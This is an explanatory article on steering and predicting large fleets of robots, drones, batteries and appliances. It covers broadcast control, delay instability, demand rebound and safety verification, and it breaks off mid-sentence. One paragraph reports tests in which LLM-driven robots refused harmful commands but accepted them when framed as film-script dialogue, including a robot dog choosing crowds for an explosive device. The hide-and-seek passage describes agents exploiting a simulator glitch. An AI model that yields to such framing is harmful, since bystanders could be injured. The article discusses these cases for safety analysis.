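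They also found that a controller can manage a large network by dividing it into clusters and sending signals to all the agents on the borders between them, along with any others needed to control a cluster. The control energy then depends on how hard each cluster is to control and how strongly the clusters affect each other, but not on the size of the whole network. This works best when the clusters are weakly connected. Amazon similarly divides its fleet by giving each warehouse floor its own coordinator, although companies that do this may care more about computing time than control energy.

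Stronger links would also reduce the energy, but they would amplify errors. If each robot in the chain of ten doubled its predecessor's value instead of halving it, an order of 1/512 km/h would change the last robot's speed by 1 km/h. An accidental error of 1 km/h at the front would grow to 512 km/h at the last robot. Pasqualetti and other co-authors later studied a related trade-off between controllability and fragility, in papers that the survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) cites.

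### One broadcast, different responses

A broadcast can separate agents if they respond to it differently. Suppose robot 1 closes its gap to the broadcast target speed at rate 1 and robot 2 does so at rate 2:

dx₁/dt = u − x₁

dx₂/dt = 2(u − x₂)

Now B is the column (1, 2) and AB is (−1, −4). These are independent, so the rank is 2. If both robots are driving at the same speed and the controller raises the target by 4 km/h, robot 2 is 1 km/h faster than robot 1 after about 0.7 units of time. A suitable sequence of targets could bring the robots to any two speeds, at least for a moment.

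*Ensemble control* means steering agents with different dynamics through one common input. Aaron Becker and Timothy Bretl applied it to a wheeled robot whose exact wheel size was unknown. A larger wheel makes the robot drive and turn faster for the same command. They treated the robot as a family of robots, one for each possible wheel size, and found sequences of commands that would bring every robot in the family close to a chosen point. Becker and Bretl wanted to cancel the differences between the robots, but a controller can also use such differences to send robots to different places.

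Since no two real robots are exactly alike, almost any fleet passes Kalman's test in this way. But when the robots are nearly alike, controlling them separately takes very large inputs. If the two rates were 1 and 1.01 instead of 1 and 2, a single step in the target speed would have to be about 270 km/h to create a difference of 1 km/h between the robots. A fleet with manufacturing differences of 1 per cent is therefore uncontrollable for most practical purposes, even though it passes the test. Cowan and colleagues had this kind of almost uncontrollable system in mind.

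A cheaper method is to broadcast a rule instead of a speed. Suppose that two identical robots are on a straight street and that each knows its own distance x from the depot. The controller broadcasts two numbers, k and v, and every robot drives at the speed kx + v. The gap between the robots now obeys

d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = k(x₁ − x₂)

A positive k widens the gap between the robots, a negative k narrows it, and v moves the pair along the street. The controller can put the robots at any two positions, as long as they stay in the same order. If it had broadcast a speed instead, it could not have changed the gap.

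Abdelgalil and Georgiou (2024), in *Collective steering in finite time*, analyse this method for identical agents in any number of dimensions. In a 2025 control-journal paper, they prove that a shared rule of this kind can rearrange n agents in n dimensions as fast as desired if each agent passes Kalman's test and the new arrangement is not a mirror image of the old one. On flat open ground, where a robot can move in any direction, a controller can therefore turn a triangle of three robots into any other triangle with the same orientation.

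The controller cannot always use the least-energy route. Suppose a formation must make a half turn around its centre. The least-energy solution sends every robot straight through the centre at the same moment. Besides colliding, the robots would then all be in the same state, and a common rule could never separate them again. They have to travel around the centre instead. Abdelgalil and Georgiou also prove that no single formula for the linear rule can vary smoothly with every desired rearrangement, so two almost identical goals may need quite different broadcasts.

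A common linear rule cannot steer each robot in a large fleet individually, either. On flat ground it has six adjustable numbers, four in the matrix that replaces k and two in v. The controller can use them to shift, turn, stretch and skew a formation of 500 robots, but it cannot move one robot and leave the other 499 in place.

### Coin tosses and shared scores

Identical agents in identical states can still act differently if they make random choices. Azuma, Yoshimura and Sugie used this idea to build a method called *stochastic broadcast control*. *Stochastic Broadcast Control of Multi-Agent Swarms* (Segall and Bruckstein, 2016) describes how the controller observes how well the whole group is doing and sends every agent the same signal, which each agent uses to set its own action. The agents do not need to communicate with each other.

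Suppose two identical robots stand side by side, and the controller wants robot 1 to be two metres ahead of robot 2. It scores the group by the square of the remaining error, so the starting score is 4 and a perfect score is 0. Each robot tosses a coin to choose between forwards and backwards, then takes a trial step of 10 centimetres in that direction. The controller then broadcasts the change in the score. Each robot continues in the direction of its trial step if the score fell and goes the opposite way if it rose.

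If robot 1 steps forwards and robot 2 backwards, the score falls to 3.24 and both continue. If they do the reverse, the score rises to 4.84 and both turn round. If they step in the same direction, the score does not change and they try again. About half of the rounds therefore make progress, even though the controller broadcasts one number and receives neither coin's result.

The method slows down as the group grows, because every robot's trial step affects the score. With 500 robots that have errors of similar size, the combined random effect of the other 499 is typically about 22 times as large as a robot's own effect. A robot would need to average over several hundred rounds to estimate fairly reliably which way to move. The slowdown may not matter much for a group that only has to spread out over an area, since many arrangements are good enough.

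Randomness can also come from the communication channel. Segall and Bruckstein analyse a swarm in which only a random subset of the agents receives the broadcast, a desired velocity. These agents become temporary leaders, while all agents keep moving towards their neighbours. In the basic version, where every neighbour has equal influence, the swarm moves in the desired direction at the desired speed multiplied by the share of agents that received the broadcast. If 100 out of 500 receive it, the swarm moves at a fifth of the desired speed. This holds only while the agents' sensing links connect the whole group. The controller cannot choose the leaders, but it does not need to know which agents they are.

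*Tracking Control for Multi-Agent Systems Using Broadcast Signals Based on Positive Realness* (Amano, Jimbo and Fujimoto, 2021) shows that giving agents different fixed settings can replace random choices. The controller broadcasts only the difference between the desired and actual total output. Each agent adds up this error over time, at a rate that depends on its own settings, and switches on or off according to the sum. The designer can therefore decide beforehand which agents should stop most readily. In a simulation with ten agents that could each contribute either 0 or 3 units, a target of 28 made all ten switch on. When the output overshot the target, the two agents set to stop most readily switched off.

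Amano and colleagues prove that the error in the total shrinks to zero if the machinery meets certain conditions. The proof still holds if some agents fail, provided the others have enough capacity. With a target of 10, for instance, five of the ten agents could drop out, because the remaining five can supply up to 15. The controller does not have to find out which agents failed. For a group of generators or motors that drive one shaft, only the total matters, so being unable to steer each agent separately may not be a drawback.

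### Correcting one robot

A channel that can move a whole group may still be unable to correct one member. Suppose robot 212 drifts towards a tram line while the other 499 robots are where they should be. A broadcast speed order that slows robot 212 slows all of them. Coin tosses don't solve this problem, because if the controller scores the group only by robot 212's error, robot 212 will move in the right direction but each of the other robots will move just as far in a random direction every round.

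The usual solution is to address commands to individual agents. In the linear model, each address adds a column to B, so 500 addresses give 500 independent inputs. This is cheap for a delivery fleet on a mobile network, so a company that relies only on broadcasts does so by choice. Even with individual addressing, the controller must notice that something is wrong and identify the robot before it can send the right command.

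The controller can avoid that step by broadcasting a condition, such as "any robot within five metres of the tram line, stop". Like the rule kx + v, this message makes each robot's response depend on its own state. It works only if robot 212 can determine its position accurately. If a fault in its positioning system is making it drift, the robot may calculate that it is more than five metres from the tram line and keep going.

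## Why can a group surprise people who know all its rules?

Suppose a company runs 500 identical home batteries. A controller broadcasts the gap between their total output and what the grid needs, and every battery changes its output by 0.001 of that gap per second. This works well, so the company connects another 500 identical batteries. The total output now swings above and below the target, and the swings grow, even though every battery still follows the same rule and none has a fault.

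### Old information in a larger group

The swings come from delay. Engineers call the strength of a correction its *gain*. With n batteries, the total gain is K = 0.001n per second. If each correction uses information that is τ seconds old, the error x obeys

dx/dt = −K x(t − τ)

A larger K would remove the error sooner if there were no delay. The delay makes the batteries keep pushing for τ seconds after the error has gone, so a strong push creates a new error in the opposite direction.

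To find the limit, suppose the error swings forever without growing or shrinking, as x = cos(ωt). The left side of the equation is then −ω sin(ωt), and the right side is −K cos(ωt − ωτ). The two sides are equal if ω = K and ωτ = π/2, which means that the information is a quarter of a cycle old. The group is stable only while Kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57. If the information is 2 seconds old, the largest stable group has 785 batteries:

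| Batteries | Kτ | What happens to an error |
|---:|---:|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | It fades without overshooting |
| 500 | 1.0 | It swings every 9.4 seconds, and each peak is less than a quarter of the last |
| 785 | 1.57 | It swings every 8 seconds and fades extremely slowly |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | It swings every 7.5 seconds and nearly doubles each time |

A trial with 100 batteries would not reveal the problem. In practice, the swings stop growing once the batteries reach their maximum output, but by then the whole fleet may be swinging between its limits.

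Dividing the gain by n fixes this. If each battery corrects the error at 0.5/n per second, the total gain is 0.5 and Kτ is 1 for a fleet of any size. The controller can do the division before it broadcasts, so the batteries do not need the value of n. The controller does need a roughly correct count, because if it divides by 500 when 1,000 batteries receive the broadcast, the swings return. With this fix, however, a larger fleet corrects errors no faster than a small one. Longer delays also require gentler corrections. For agents that act in rounds, *Faster Consensus via a Sparser Controller* (2023) gives a limit on how much of an error the group may correct per round. The limit is twice the error if the information is fresh, the whole error if it is one round old, and only about 28 per cent of the error if it is five rounds old.

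Delay also changes the comparison between networks. Olfati-Saber (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, shows that the averaging rule tolerates delays below π/(2λₙ), where λₙ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian. For 100 robots on a ring, λₙ is 4, so if a unit of time is one second, the limit is about 0.39 seconds. For a star of 100 robots, λₙ is 100 and the limit is about 0.016 seconds. The star agreed far faster than the ring when messages arrived instantly, but it tolerates much less delay. Olfati-Saber concludes that hubs are a poor choice for reaching agreement.

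That conclusion depends on each agent comparing its neighbour's old value with its own equally old value. Atay (2016), in *On the duality between consensus problems and Markov processes*, proves that a connected group agrees however long the delay if each agent uses its own current value and only the neighbours' values are old. This holds even if the links change over time, according to *Stability of continuous-time distributed consensus algorithms*. So a designer can sometimes remove the danger by having each agent use its own current value. This is harder for the batteries, because the broadcast error already contains every battery's old output.

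### Thermostats and car chargers in step

Differences between agents can make a group more tolerant of delay. In a model with four agents, *Optimal flock formation induced by agent heterogeneity* (2025) finds that identical agents can agree only if the delay is below 0.306 time units, whereas agents with a well-chosen mix of gains can agree with delays of up to 0.98. Large groups of household appliances rely instead on differences in timing, which a shared signal can remove.

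If 900 air conditioners each run for 20 minutes of every hour and start at different times, about 300 are on at any moment. Suppose a utility switches them all off for ten minutes to save power. The 300 homes whose cooling was interrupted still need it, and another 150 become warm enough to need it too. When the utility lets the machines run again, about 450 start together. Many then finish at similar times, so demand drops and later rises again.

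*Safe Protocols for Generating Power Pulses with Heterogeneous Populations* (2012) simulates such a pause. The group normally used 60 megawatts, but after ten minutes off, its power use peaked above 100 megawatts and then oscillated. *Large-Scale Demonstration of Precise Demand Response Provided by Residential Heating Systems* (2018) tested real heat pumps, which produced a rebound of 64.8 kilowatts when the controller released them all at noon. When it released them at different times, the rebound stayed below 32.6 kilowatts.

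A shared price can make devices switch together, as a switching signal would, even if every device responds sensibly. *Optimal Power Consumption for Demand Response of Thermostatically Controlled Loads* (2016) proves that, in the simplest case, the cheapest schedule for a group of thermostats turns them all on whenever the price is below a single threshold and all off whenever it is above, so switching together is the correct solution to the problem the designer set.

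Electric cars can cause the same problem on a larger scale. In *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, Hirth (2026) simulated a German neighbourhood of 100 homes, where demand peaked at 143 kilowatts on winter evenings before price-responsive cars were added. Hirth then gave 50 homes a car that charges when the wholesale price makes charging cheapest. Each car can draw up to 11 kilowatts, so all 50 charging at once can draw up to 550. With prices fixed at their 2025 values, and even after adjustment for the extra electricity the cars used, the peak rose by 260 per cent and moved into the night.

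However, if millions of cars charge in the cheapest hour, the price in that hour rises. When Hirth let the price respond to 9.5 million cars across Germany, charging spread over more hours and the adjusted peak rose by only 5 per cent. Hirth also reviewed 38 earlier simulations and concludes that the 34 that treated prices as fixed overstate the problem.

This is a strong objection to the simple account of synchronised chargers, but it has limits. The national price does little to protect a street that has far more electric cars than the rest of the country. In the model, the local peak rose by about three quarters when only a quarter of German neighbourhoods had the cars. The model also assumes that electricity retailers correctly anticipate what their customers' cars will do, although Hirth cites anecdotal evidence that they currently do not. Five of the six field studies in the review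 found a new peak. Electric cars were still fairly rare in most of the places studied, so they probably moved the national price very little.

A price that responds to demand can also fail to stabilize it. *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control* (Nazir and Hiskens, 2017) simulated 1,000 air conditioners that bid for electricity every five minutes. If their demand exceeded the capacity of the local line, the price rose. After a few hours at a high price, most of the homes had warmed to about the same level of discomfort. When the price later fell very low, demand oscillated strongly and repeatedly hit the line's limit. Giving the homes different target temperatures made little difference, because each bid depended on how far a home was from its own target. Hirth's model calculates prices and charging together, so it cannot produce such oscillations.

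### More combinations than anyone can test

Engineers could avoid such surprises by testing every situation the group can get into, but n agents with s possible states each have sⁿ joint states, which soon become too many to test as the group grows. Suppose a delivery robot has ten states, such as driving, charging and waiting to cross, and a test program checks a million joint states per second. The program can check all 10 billion joint states of 10 robots in less than three hours. It would need about 32 years for 15 robots and more than three million years for 20.

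Testers can check small groups instead. If each robot has ten states, two robots have 100 joint states and three have 1,000. This finds faults that need two or three robots, but it can miss faults that need more. Suppose each robot at a four-way crossing gives way to the robot on its right. With two or three robots, at least one has nobody on its right and can go, so every test passes. When a fourth arrives, each robot waits for the one on its right and none of them moves.

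The count falls sharply if it does not matter which robot is in which state. With ten states, 500 interchangeable robots have about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible head counts (how many robots are in each state), compared with 10⁵⁰⁰ joint states. Checking every head count would still take nearly 190,000 years. This is one reason for using mean-field models, which describe a very large group by the share of its members in each state. But the jam at the crossing cannot be detected from head counts, because it depends on where the four robots are.

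Ten thousand robots that simply follow a broadcast speed are about as easy to predict as ten, so the World Economic Forum's *Forget about 'killer robots'* goes too far when it argues that unpredictability grows exponentially with the number of agents. Yet two agents can be enough to surprise people. The article describes programs that edit Wikipedia automatically, whose code anyone can study. Pairs of these programs undid each other's edits for several years before anyone noticed. Each program followed its rules and was meant to improve the encyclopaedia, but Wikipedia had no central system to coordinate them.

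### Thresholds and small differences

Many agents act only when some quantity passes a limit. Suppose 500 delivery robots return to charge when their batteries fall below 20 per cent, and the dispatcher broadcasts a new limit of 21 per cent. If the robots' charge levels are spread evenly between 20 and 100 per cent, about six turn back. If instead they all left the depot fully charged and their levels are now spread evenly between 20 and 22 per cent, the same message and rule send back about 250. Similarly, many of the air conditioners simulated by Nazir and Hiskens had nearly equal bids, so a price that moved only between 20 and 30 dollars per megawatt-hour made their demand jump up and down.

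The effect can be even stronger when agents respond to each other. Suppose each of 100 robots on a crowded street takes a detour once a certain number of the others have done so. This threshold is 0 for the first robot, 1 for the second, and so on up to 99. The first robot leaves, which prompts the second, and eventually all 100 take the detour. If the second robot's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first robot would leave and no others would follow. The average threshold would be only 0.01 higher, so an engineer who knew the average very precisely could still get the outcome completely wrong. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this effect in human crowds in 1978.

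In some systems, small errors grow even without thresholds. If an error in a robot's predicted position doubles every minute, one centimetre becomes ten metres in ten minutes. A sensor ten times as accurate would extend the useful forecast by only about three minutes. Winfield and colleagues note that swarms also typically involve randomness, so even someone who knew the rules and the starting state exactly could predict only probabilities.

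Some groups shrink differences instead of amplifying them. The averaging rule does this when messages arrive promptly, so a small error in a starting speed stays small. But it can be hard to tell by inspection whether a group will shrink differences or amplify them. Olfati-Saber gives the example of a stable vehicle formation that becomes unstable when vehicle 1 also starts using its position relative to vehicle 6, because the new link changes the eigenvalues of the network.

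### Rules that nobody wrote

An engineer can write down what each of the agents described so far does, but cannot do this for agents that learn. An agent's *policy* is the rule that turns its observations into actions. A learned policy is a neural network with perhaps millions of weights. An engineer can print out every weight and still be unable to predict what the agent would do in a situation that did not occur in training.

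Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in teams of one to three. The hiders scored a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite score. The playing area contained walls, movable boxes and ramps, but the agents earned no points for using them. At first the hiders only ran away and the seekers only chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes and locking the boxes in place. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in. Ten million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there.

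The researchers expected the contest to end at this point. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent move itself even when it was off the ground, so an agent gripping the box beneath it moved the box too. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before they built their shelter. Baker and colleagues wrote that these last two strategies surprised them, although they had designed the game and chosen the scoring.

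The strategies that emerged also depended on how the agents were trained. When the playing area varied less, fewer of the strategies appeared, and with much smaller batches of training data the agents never reached the stage of locking the ramps away. Knowing the rules was therefore not enough to predict the strategies. In the main experiments all agents shared one policy, so a trick learned in training was available to every seeker at once.

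This experiment can also be read in a more reassuring way, because the surprise happened in a simulator, where it did no harm, and the researchers could watch the strategy and explain it. A company that trains a fleet centrally could study a policy this way before releasing it, and could stop training once the policy is in use. But it cannot watch the policy in every situation the fleet will meet.

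More recent work suggests that this gap remains with robots that use large language models. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes tests in which such robots refused openly harmful commands but accepted them when researchers presented them as dialogue for a film script. One robot dog picked out crowds as places for an explosive device. Barez argues that no factory test can predict what such a model will do with an unfamiliar object in a messy home. The tests show that good behaviour on one wording of a request is weak evidence of good behaviour on another. Because they used deliberate tricks, they do not show how often a group of robots would go wrong by accident.

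### Plans that people can read, and platoons

A central controller can make a group easier to predict, because people or programs can check its plan before the agents carry it out. Suppose a ten-minute show has 500 drones and a plan that gives every drone's position ten times a second. To find possible collisions, a program calculates the distance between each of 124,750 pairs of drones at 6,000 moments. That is about 750 million distances, which an ordinary computer can calculate in seconds. The program needs to examine only the joint states on the planned path, not all those the drones could get into. The designers of the Texas drone formation relied on checks of this kind. The check is valid only while the agents follow the plan, and in the wind over Melbourne they left it.

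A broadcast can also remove a surprise that local rules create. In a *platoon*, automated cars drive close behind each other. Under the simplest rule, each car measures the gap to the car ahead by radar and keeps it constant. This may work very well in a test with two cars. However, *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings* (Seiler, Pant and Hedrick, 2004) gives an example of a controller that lets spacing errors grow by up to 21 per cent from each car to the next. The growth is greatest when the gap widens and narrows about once every seven seconds. An error of one metre then becomes 6.7 metres ten cars further back, and would reach 45 metres after 20 cars if they did not collide first.

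Seiler and colleagues prove that a better linear controller cannot solve this problem as long as identical cars keep a constant distance and use only the gap ahead. Let T(ω) be the factor by which an error at frequency ω changes from one car to the next. Any stable controller must satisfy

∫ ln|T(ω)| / ω² dω ≥ 0

where the integral runs over all positive frequencies. The logarithm is negative at frequencies where errors shrink. Errors do shrink at very high frequencies, because a heavy car cannot follow a very fast wobble. For the whole integral to be at least zero, the logarithm must be positive somewhere else, so at some frequency errors grow.

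The lead car can solve this problem by broadcasting its position. Each follower then corrects both its gap to the car ahead and its distance from the leader. With equal weight on the two, the largest growth factor falls from 1.21 to 0.605. An error of one metre then shrinks to less than a centimetre after ten steps, and adding cars to the end of the platoon no longer makes it much more sensitive to disturbances. This calculation assumes the broadcast arrives without delay.

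Cars can also avoid the problem without a broadcast by leaving larger gaps at higher speeds, but that takes up more road. Also watching the car behind does not help if each car gives both gaps equal weight, because the platoon still becomes more sensitive as it gets longer. Following only the leader's broadcast would keep spacing errors from spreading along the line, but cars would still need radar to respond when the car directly ahead slowed unexpectedly.

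## Which methods can predict or bound what a large group does?

The designers of a drone show can check every moment of the plan because the drones should only follow that plan. A delivery fleet has no such plan, since orders, pedestrians and weather keep changing what the robots do. Engineers can still predict the fleet's average behaviour, work out the worst it could do, restrict each robot's next move, run the fleet many times and count the failures, or train a program to forecast what the fleet will do. These methods take very different amounts of effort, and an accurate forecast of average behaviour may not help keep two robots apart.

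### Predicting the average

Mean-field models, which track only the share of a group in each state, require the least computation of these methods. The engineer supplies the starting shares and the rates at which agents switch between states, and the model gives the shares at any later time.

Suppose that working robots leave to charge at a rate of 0.2 per hour and charging robots return to work at a rate of 0.8 per hour. With c for the share that is charging,

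dc/dt = 0.2(1 − c) − 0.8c

The first term is the flow of robots to the chargers and the second is the flow back. If every robot starts with a full battery, c rises to about 13 per cent after an hour and settles at 20 per cent. The number of robots does not appear in the equation, so the calculation takes no longer for five million robots than for 500. To track location, engineers can use a density over the map instead of shares. *Robust optimal density control of robotic swarms* (2022) models this density with a Kolmogorov forward equation, which combines the robots' planned movement with their random drift.

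*Strategic Sacrifice* (2024) uses a mean-field model to estimate how much work a swarm of inspection robots gets done. Some robots navigate by dead reckoning, estimating their position from their own movements, so they may get lost. The model has four states, and only dead-reckoning robots that are not lost count as productive. Setting the rates of change to zero gives the long-run share of productive robots.

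A real group will deviate from the equation because, as *Mean Field Behaviour of Collaborative Multi-Agent Foragers* (2021) explains, the randomness disappears only in the limit of infinitely many agents. If n agents vary independently with standard deviation s, their average has standard deviation s/√n. If each robot is charging with probability 0.2, s is √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.4. In a fleet of 500, the share that is charging therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.018, so the number charging is typically 100 plus or minus 9. In a fleet of 10,000, the standard deviation is 0.004, and the number is typically 2,000 plus or minus 40.

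A shock that affects every agent does not shrink in this way. If it has standard deviation m, then

variance of the average = s²/n + m²

For example, each robot's daily energy use might vary by 10 per cent because of factors specific to that robot and by another 3 per cent because of the weather, which affects all the robots together. In the average over 10,000 robots, the individual variation falls to 0.1 per cent, but the weather variation stays at 3 per cent. An engineer can include the weather in the model and get accurate shares for a cold day and for a mild one, but predicting the shares for a future day still requires a weather forecast.

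The mean-field model also assumes that agents are interchangeable and that no single one matters. This assumption fails for the street of 100 robots, where each robot takes a detour once enough others have. The model treats their thresholds as spread evenly between 0 and 1, so when any share x of the robots has left, exactly a share x has thresholds at or below x. Every x is therefore an equilibrium, and the model cannot predict whether one robot or all 100 will take the detour, because that depends on the second robot's threshold.

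### Bounding the worst case

A *reachable set* contains all the states a system could get into within a given time. For safety, engineers usually calculate it backwards, as Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in the tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. They start from the states they want to avoid, such as two aircraft less than five miles apart, and find all the earlier states from which the controller might be unable to prevent them. (Strictly, the tutorial calls this a reachable *tube* and uses "set" for the states at exactly the end of the period.)

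The method needs the equations of motion, the forbidden states, and limits on both the controller's commands and the disturbances. From these it computes the states to avoid and the commands that keep the system out of them. The calculation assumes that the disturbance responds to every command in the worst possible way. Real wind does not respond to commands, but the guarantee has to cover every possible wind, including the worst one for a given command.

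For a single robot approaching a tram line, a formula is enough to define the set of states to avoid. If the robot's brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, and wet leaves can reduce that by up to a quarter, it can need up to v²/3 metres to stop from speed v. At 3 metres per second, it must begin braking at least 3 metres before the line. The set to avoid contains every combination of speed and distance in which the robot is less than v²/3 metres from the line.

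In more complicated cases, a program divides the possible states into a grid of cells and works backwards from the last time step, K. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) give the rule in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*:

V(x, k) = min{ ℓ(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d), k+1) }

Here ℓ(x) is the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the tram line, and it is zero or negative in a forbidden state. The controller chooses the command u, the disturbance is d, and f gives the next state. V is the largest margin that the controller can guarantee to maintain from step k to the end. The program starts at the last step, where V equals ℓ, and works backward one step at a time, computing V for every cell. The states to avoid are those where V is zero or negative.

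The difficulty is the number of cells. A vehicle with four state variables (two coordinates, a heading and a speed) needs 100 million cells if each axis has 100 points. Ten vehicles have 40 variables and need 10⁸⁰ cells. A computer that processed a billion billion cells per second would take about 3 × 10⁵⁴ years for one time step. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) puts the practical limit at approximately five dimensions. Hardware has improved since, but with 100 points per axis, each additional variable multiplies the work by 100.

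One way to avoid the full grid is to split the system. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (Chen, Herbert and Tomlin, 2016) shows how to calculate reachable sets for parts of a system and recombine them without losing accuracy, and demonstrates this on a six-variable model of a quadrotor drone. Ten vehicles would need only ten grids of 100 million cells each if they could not affect each other, but vehicles that might collide do.

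Engineers can analyse collisions one pair of vehicles at a time. Ten vehicles form 45 pairs, but if the vehicles are identical, one calculation covers every pair. But a vehicle may avoid one neighbour by swerving into another. Bansal and colleagues describe a method that adds a central program to coordinate the pairwise manoeuvres. Its developers proved that it keeps three vehicles apart and simulated it with eight.

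A planner can also rank the vehicles. The first plans its route as if it were alone, and each later vehicle treats those ranked above it as moving obstacles. Each vehicle reserves a path through space and time with enough room to correct for wind. Ranking keeps the computation from growing exponentially with the number of vehicles. Researchers have simulated the method for drones over San Francisco in winds of up to 11 metres per second. It suits a fleet with a central controller, which can issue the ranks and reservations. However, low-ranked vehicles may have to take long detours, and the safety guarantee covers only one intruding vehicle.

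If no exact shortcut exists, engineers can treat some of the variables as disturbances. The calculation then catches every dangerous state, but it may also mark some safe states as dangerous. If it marks too many, a crowded fleet could have no permitted way to move.

The newest approach replaces the grid with a neural network that estimates V for any state. Feng and colleagues train their network one block of time at a time, working backwards from the last step, and penalize it more for calling a dangerous state safe than for calling a safe state dangerous. They report accurate results for systems with up to 80 variables, as many as 20 of the vehicles above would have. But the 80-variable system was an abstract "publisher–subscriber" system, and their vehicle benchmark had only two vehicles, in a narrow passage.

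Using a network also weakens the guarantee. *ConDR* (2026), which trains networks to overstate danger, proves that the exact solution of its equation is safe but notes that the network only approximates that solution. If such a network marks a state as safe, the company has a reason to test that state but no proof that it is safe.

### Restricting the next move

A company may not need to know everything its fleet could do if each robot can rule out dangerous moves as it goes. A *barrier function* h measures how far the current state is from danger. It is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The controller may choose only commands that satisfy

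dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The margin h may shrink, but the permitted rate of shrinking falls to zero as h does. It follows that h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

Suppose two robots are travelling along a straight pavement, and the rear robot must stay at least 1 metre behind the front one. If the gap is g, the barrier function is h = g − 1, and dh/dt is the front robot's speed minus the rear robot's. With α = 0.5 per second, the rear robot may close in at up to 2 metres per second when the gap is 5 metres, at up to 1 metre per second when it is 3 metres, and not at all when it is 1 metre. If the dispatcher orders a speed that closes in faster than this, the robot's onboard program reduces it to the highest permitted speed. Otherwise, the program leaves the order unchanged. A mistaken broadcast could still send the whole fleet the wrong way, but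 it could not make a robot hit the one in front.

Two robots approaching each other head-on can split the limit on their closing speed equally, so that at a gap of 5 metres each may move at up to 1 metre per second. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) describes this arrangement, which lets each robot calculate its own limit without knowing the other's command. The arrangement depends on both robots keeping to their half.

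The method needs a model of how the robots move, their current positions, and a suitable h. It gives the set of commands permitted at the present moment, and the computation per robot depends on how many neighbours it has, not on the size of the fleet. The proof assumes that the robots start in a safe state and can always carry out a permitted command. Real brakes can violate the second assumption. If the front robot is parked 5 metres ahead, the rule permits the rear robot to approach at 2 metres per second. A robot that can brake at only 0.4 metres per second squared needs 5 metres to stop from that speed, but only 4 metres remain before it enters the forbidden zone. *Collision-Aware Density-Driven Control of Multi-Agent Systems via Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds a second barrier function that lowers the permitted speed as an agent nears an obstacle, so that it has time to brake.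 In a crowd, the limits from several neighbours and the robot's own motors may conflict, leaving no permitted command.

Finding a good h by hand is hard for agents with complicated dynamics, such as drones. Zhang and colleagues trained one neural network to represent h and another to choose the commands. They trained both with eight simulated agents and tested them with up to 1,024 in an area of fixed size. The *safety rate*, the share of agents that never collided with anything, stayed above 80 per cent with more than 1,000 agents. That is a good result after training with only eight, but it still allows up to about 200 agents to collide. In separate tests with more room and 128 obstacles, over 98 per cent of agents reached their goals without a collision in groups of both 256 and 1,024, so crowding seems to have been a bigger problem than the number of agents.

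These tests are also relevant to the choice between central and local control. With more than 32 agents, a handwritten barrier method that calculated all the agents' commands together needed more computing power than was available. The learned local controller did not have this problem, but in dense groups more of its agents became stuck because none of them could resolve a deadlock. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a higher-level planner to resolve deadlocks.

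The paper proves that a function that satisfies its conditions keeps a group of any size safe, but it describes verifying this for a trained network as difficult, if not impossible. The evidence for the network itself comes from tests, including 32 trials in which six real drones exchanged places without colliding. The controller needs only local information, but in these trials it ran on a laptop that sent the drones their targets by radio.

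For very large swarms, some researchers apply barrier functions to the swarm's density instead of to individual agents. *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* (2026) describes such a method, still under development, in which the amount of computation does not depend on the number of agents. *Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control* (Gao, Pascual and colleagues, 2026) derives rules for individual agents that agree with the density model as the swarm becomes very large. A limit on density could keep a square from filling up with robots, but the robots would still need a rule about the distance between them to avoid collisions.

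### What 1,000 clean runs can show

Simulation requires less than any of these methods. The engineer needs a program that imitates the fleet and a definition of failure, but no barrier function or grid. The agents can run any software, including neural networks that nobody can analyse.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 1,000 independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is 5 per cent when p is about 0.003, so a company that sees 1,000 clean runs can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. After n clean runs, the upper limit is about 3/n, so showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million clean runs. A single failure in 1,000 runs raises the limit to about 0.47 per cent. The 32 successful drone trials, if independent, show only that the failure rate was below about 9 per cent.

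The number of agents does not appear in this calculation, so a fleet of 5,000 needs no more runs than a fleet of five, although each run takes longer.

A failure rate of 0.3 per cent would still allow 15 failed deliveries a day in a fleet that makes 5,000. The limit also holds only if the tested conditions recur in the same proportions. A thousand successful drone shows in light wind would give no limit on failures in the wind over Melbourne. Bansal and colleagues argue that verification must account for all possible behaviours, which makes most simulation-based approaches insufficient. That objection is fair if a company wants a guarantee, but computing reachable sets for a whole fleet is usually infeasible too.

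Tests are less likely to be independent when a central channel connects the agents. If 1,000 robots work for a day without failing, that counts as only one day-long test for failures that stop the whole fleet, because the robots share the same software, server and weather. To bring the upper limit on the probability of such a failure down to 0.3 per cent per day, the company needs 1,000 days without one, or nearly three years, during which it should not make any important change to the software. Even then, the fleet might stop about once a year. A simulator can run through 1,000 fleet-days much faster, but it includes only the shared causes of failure that its programmers thought of.

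### Planning with a full view and with partial views

The methods above take the agents' rules as given or restrict them. Decision theorists also study how hard it is to find good rules. Their basic model, the *Markov decision process*, consists of a list of states, a list of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps.

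In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Bernstein, Givan and colleagues compare groups of agents with a single planner. They assume that the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. The time to find the best policy depends heavily on who sees what:
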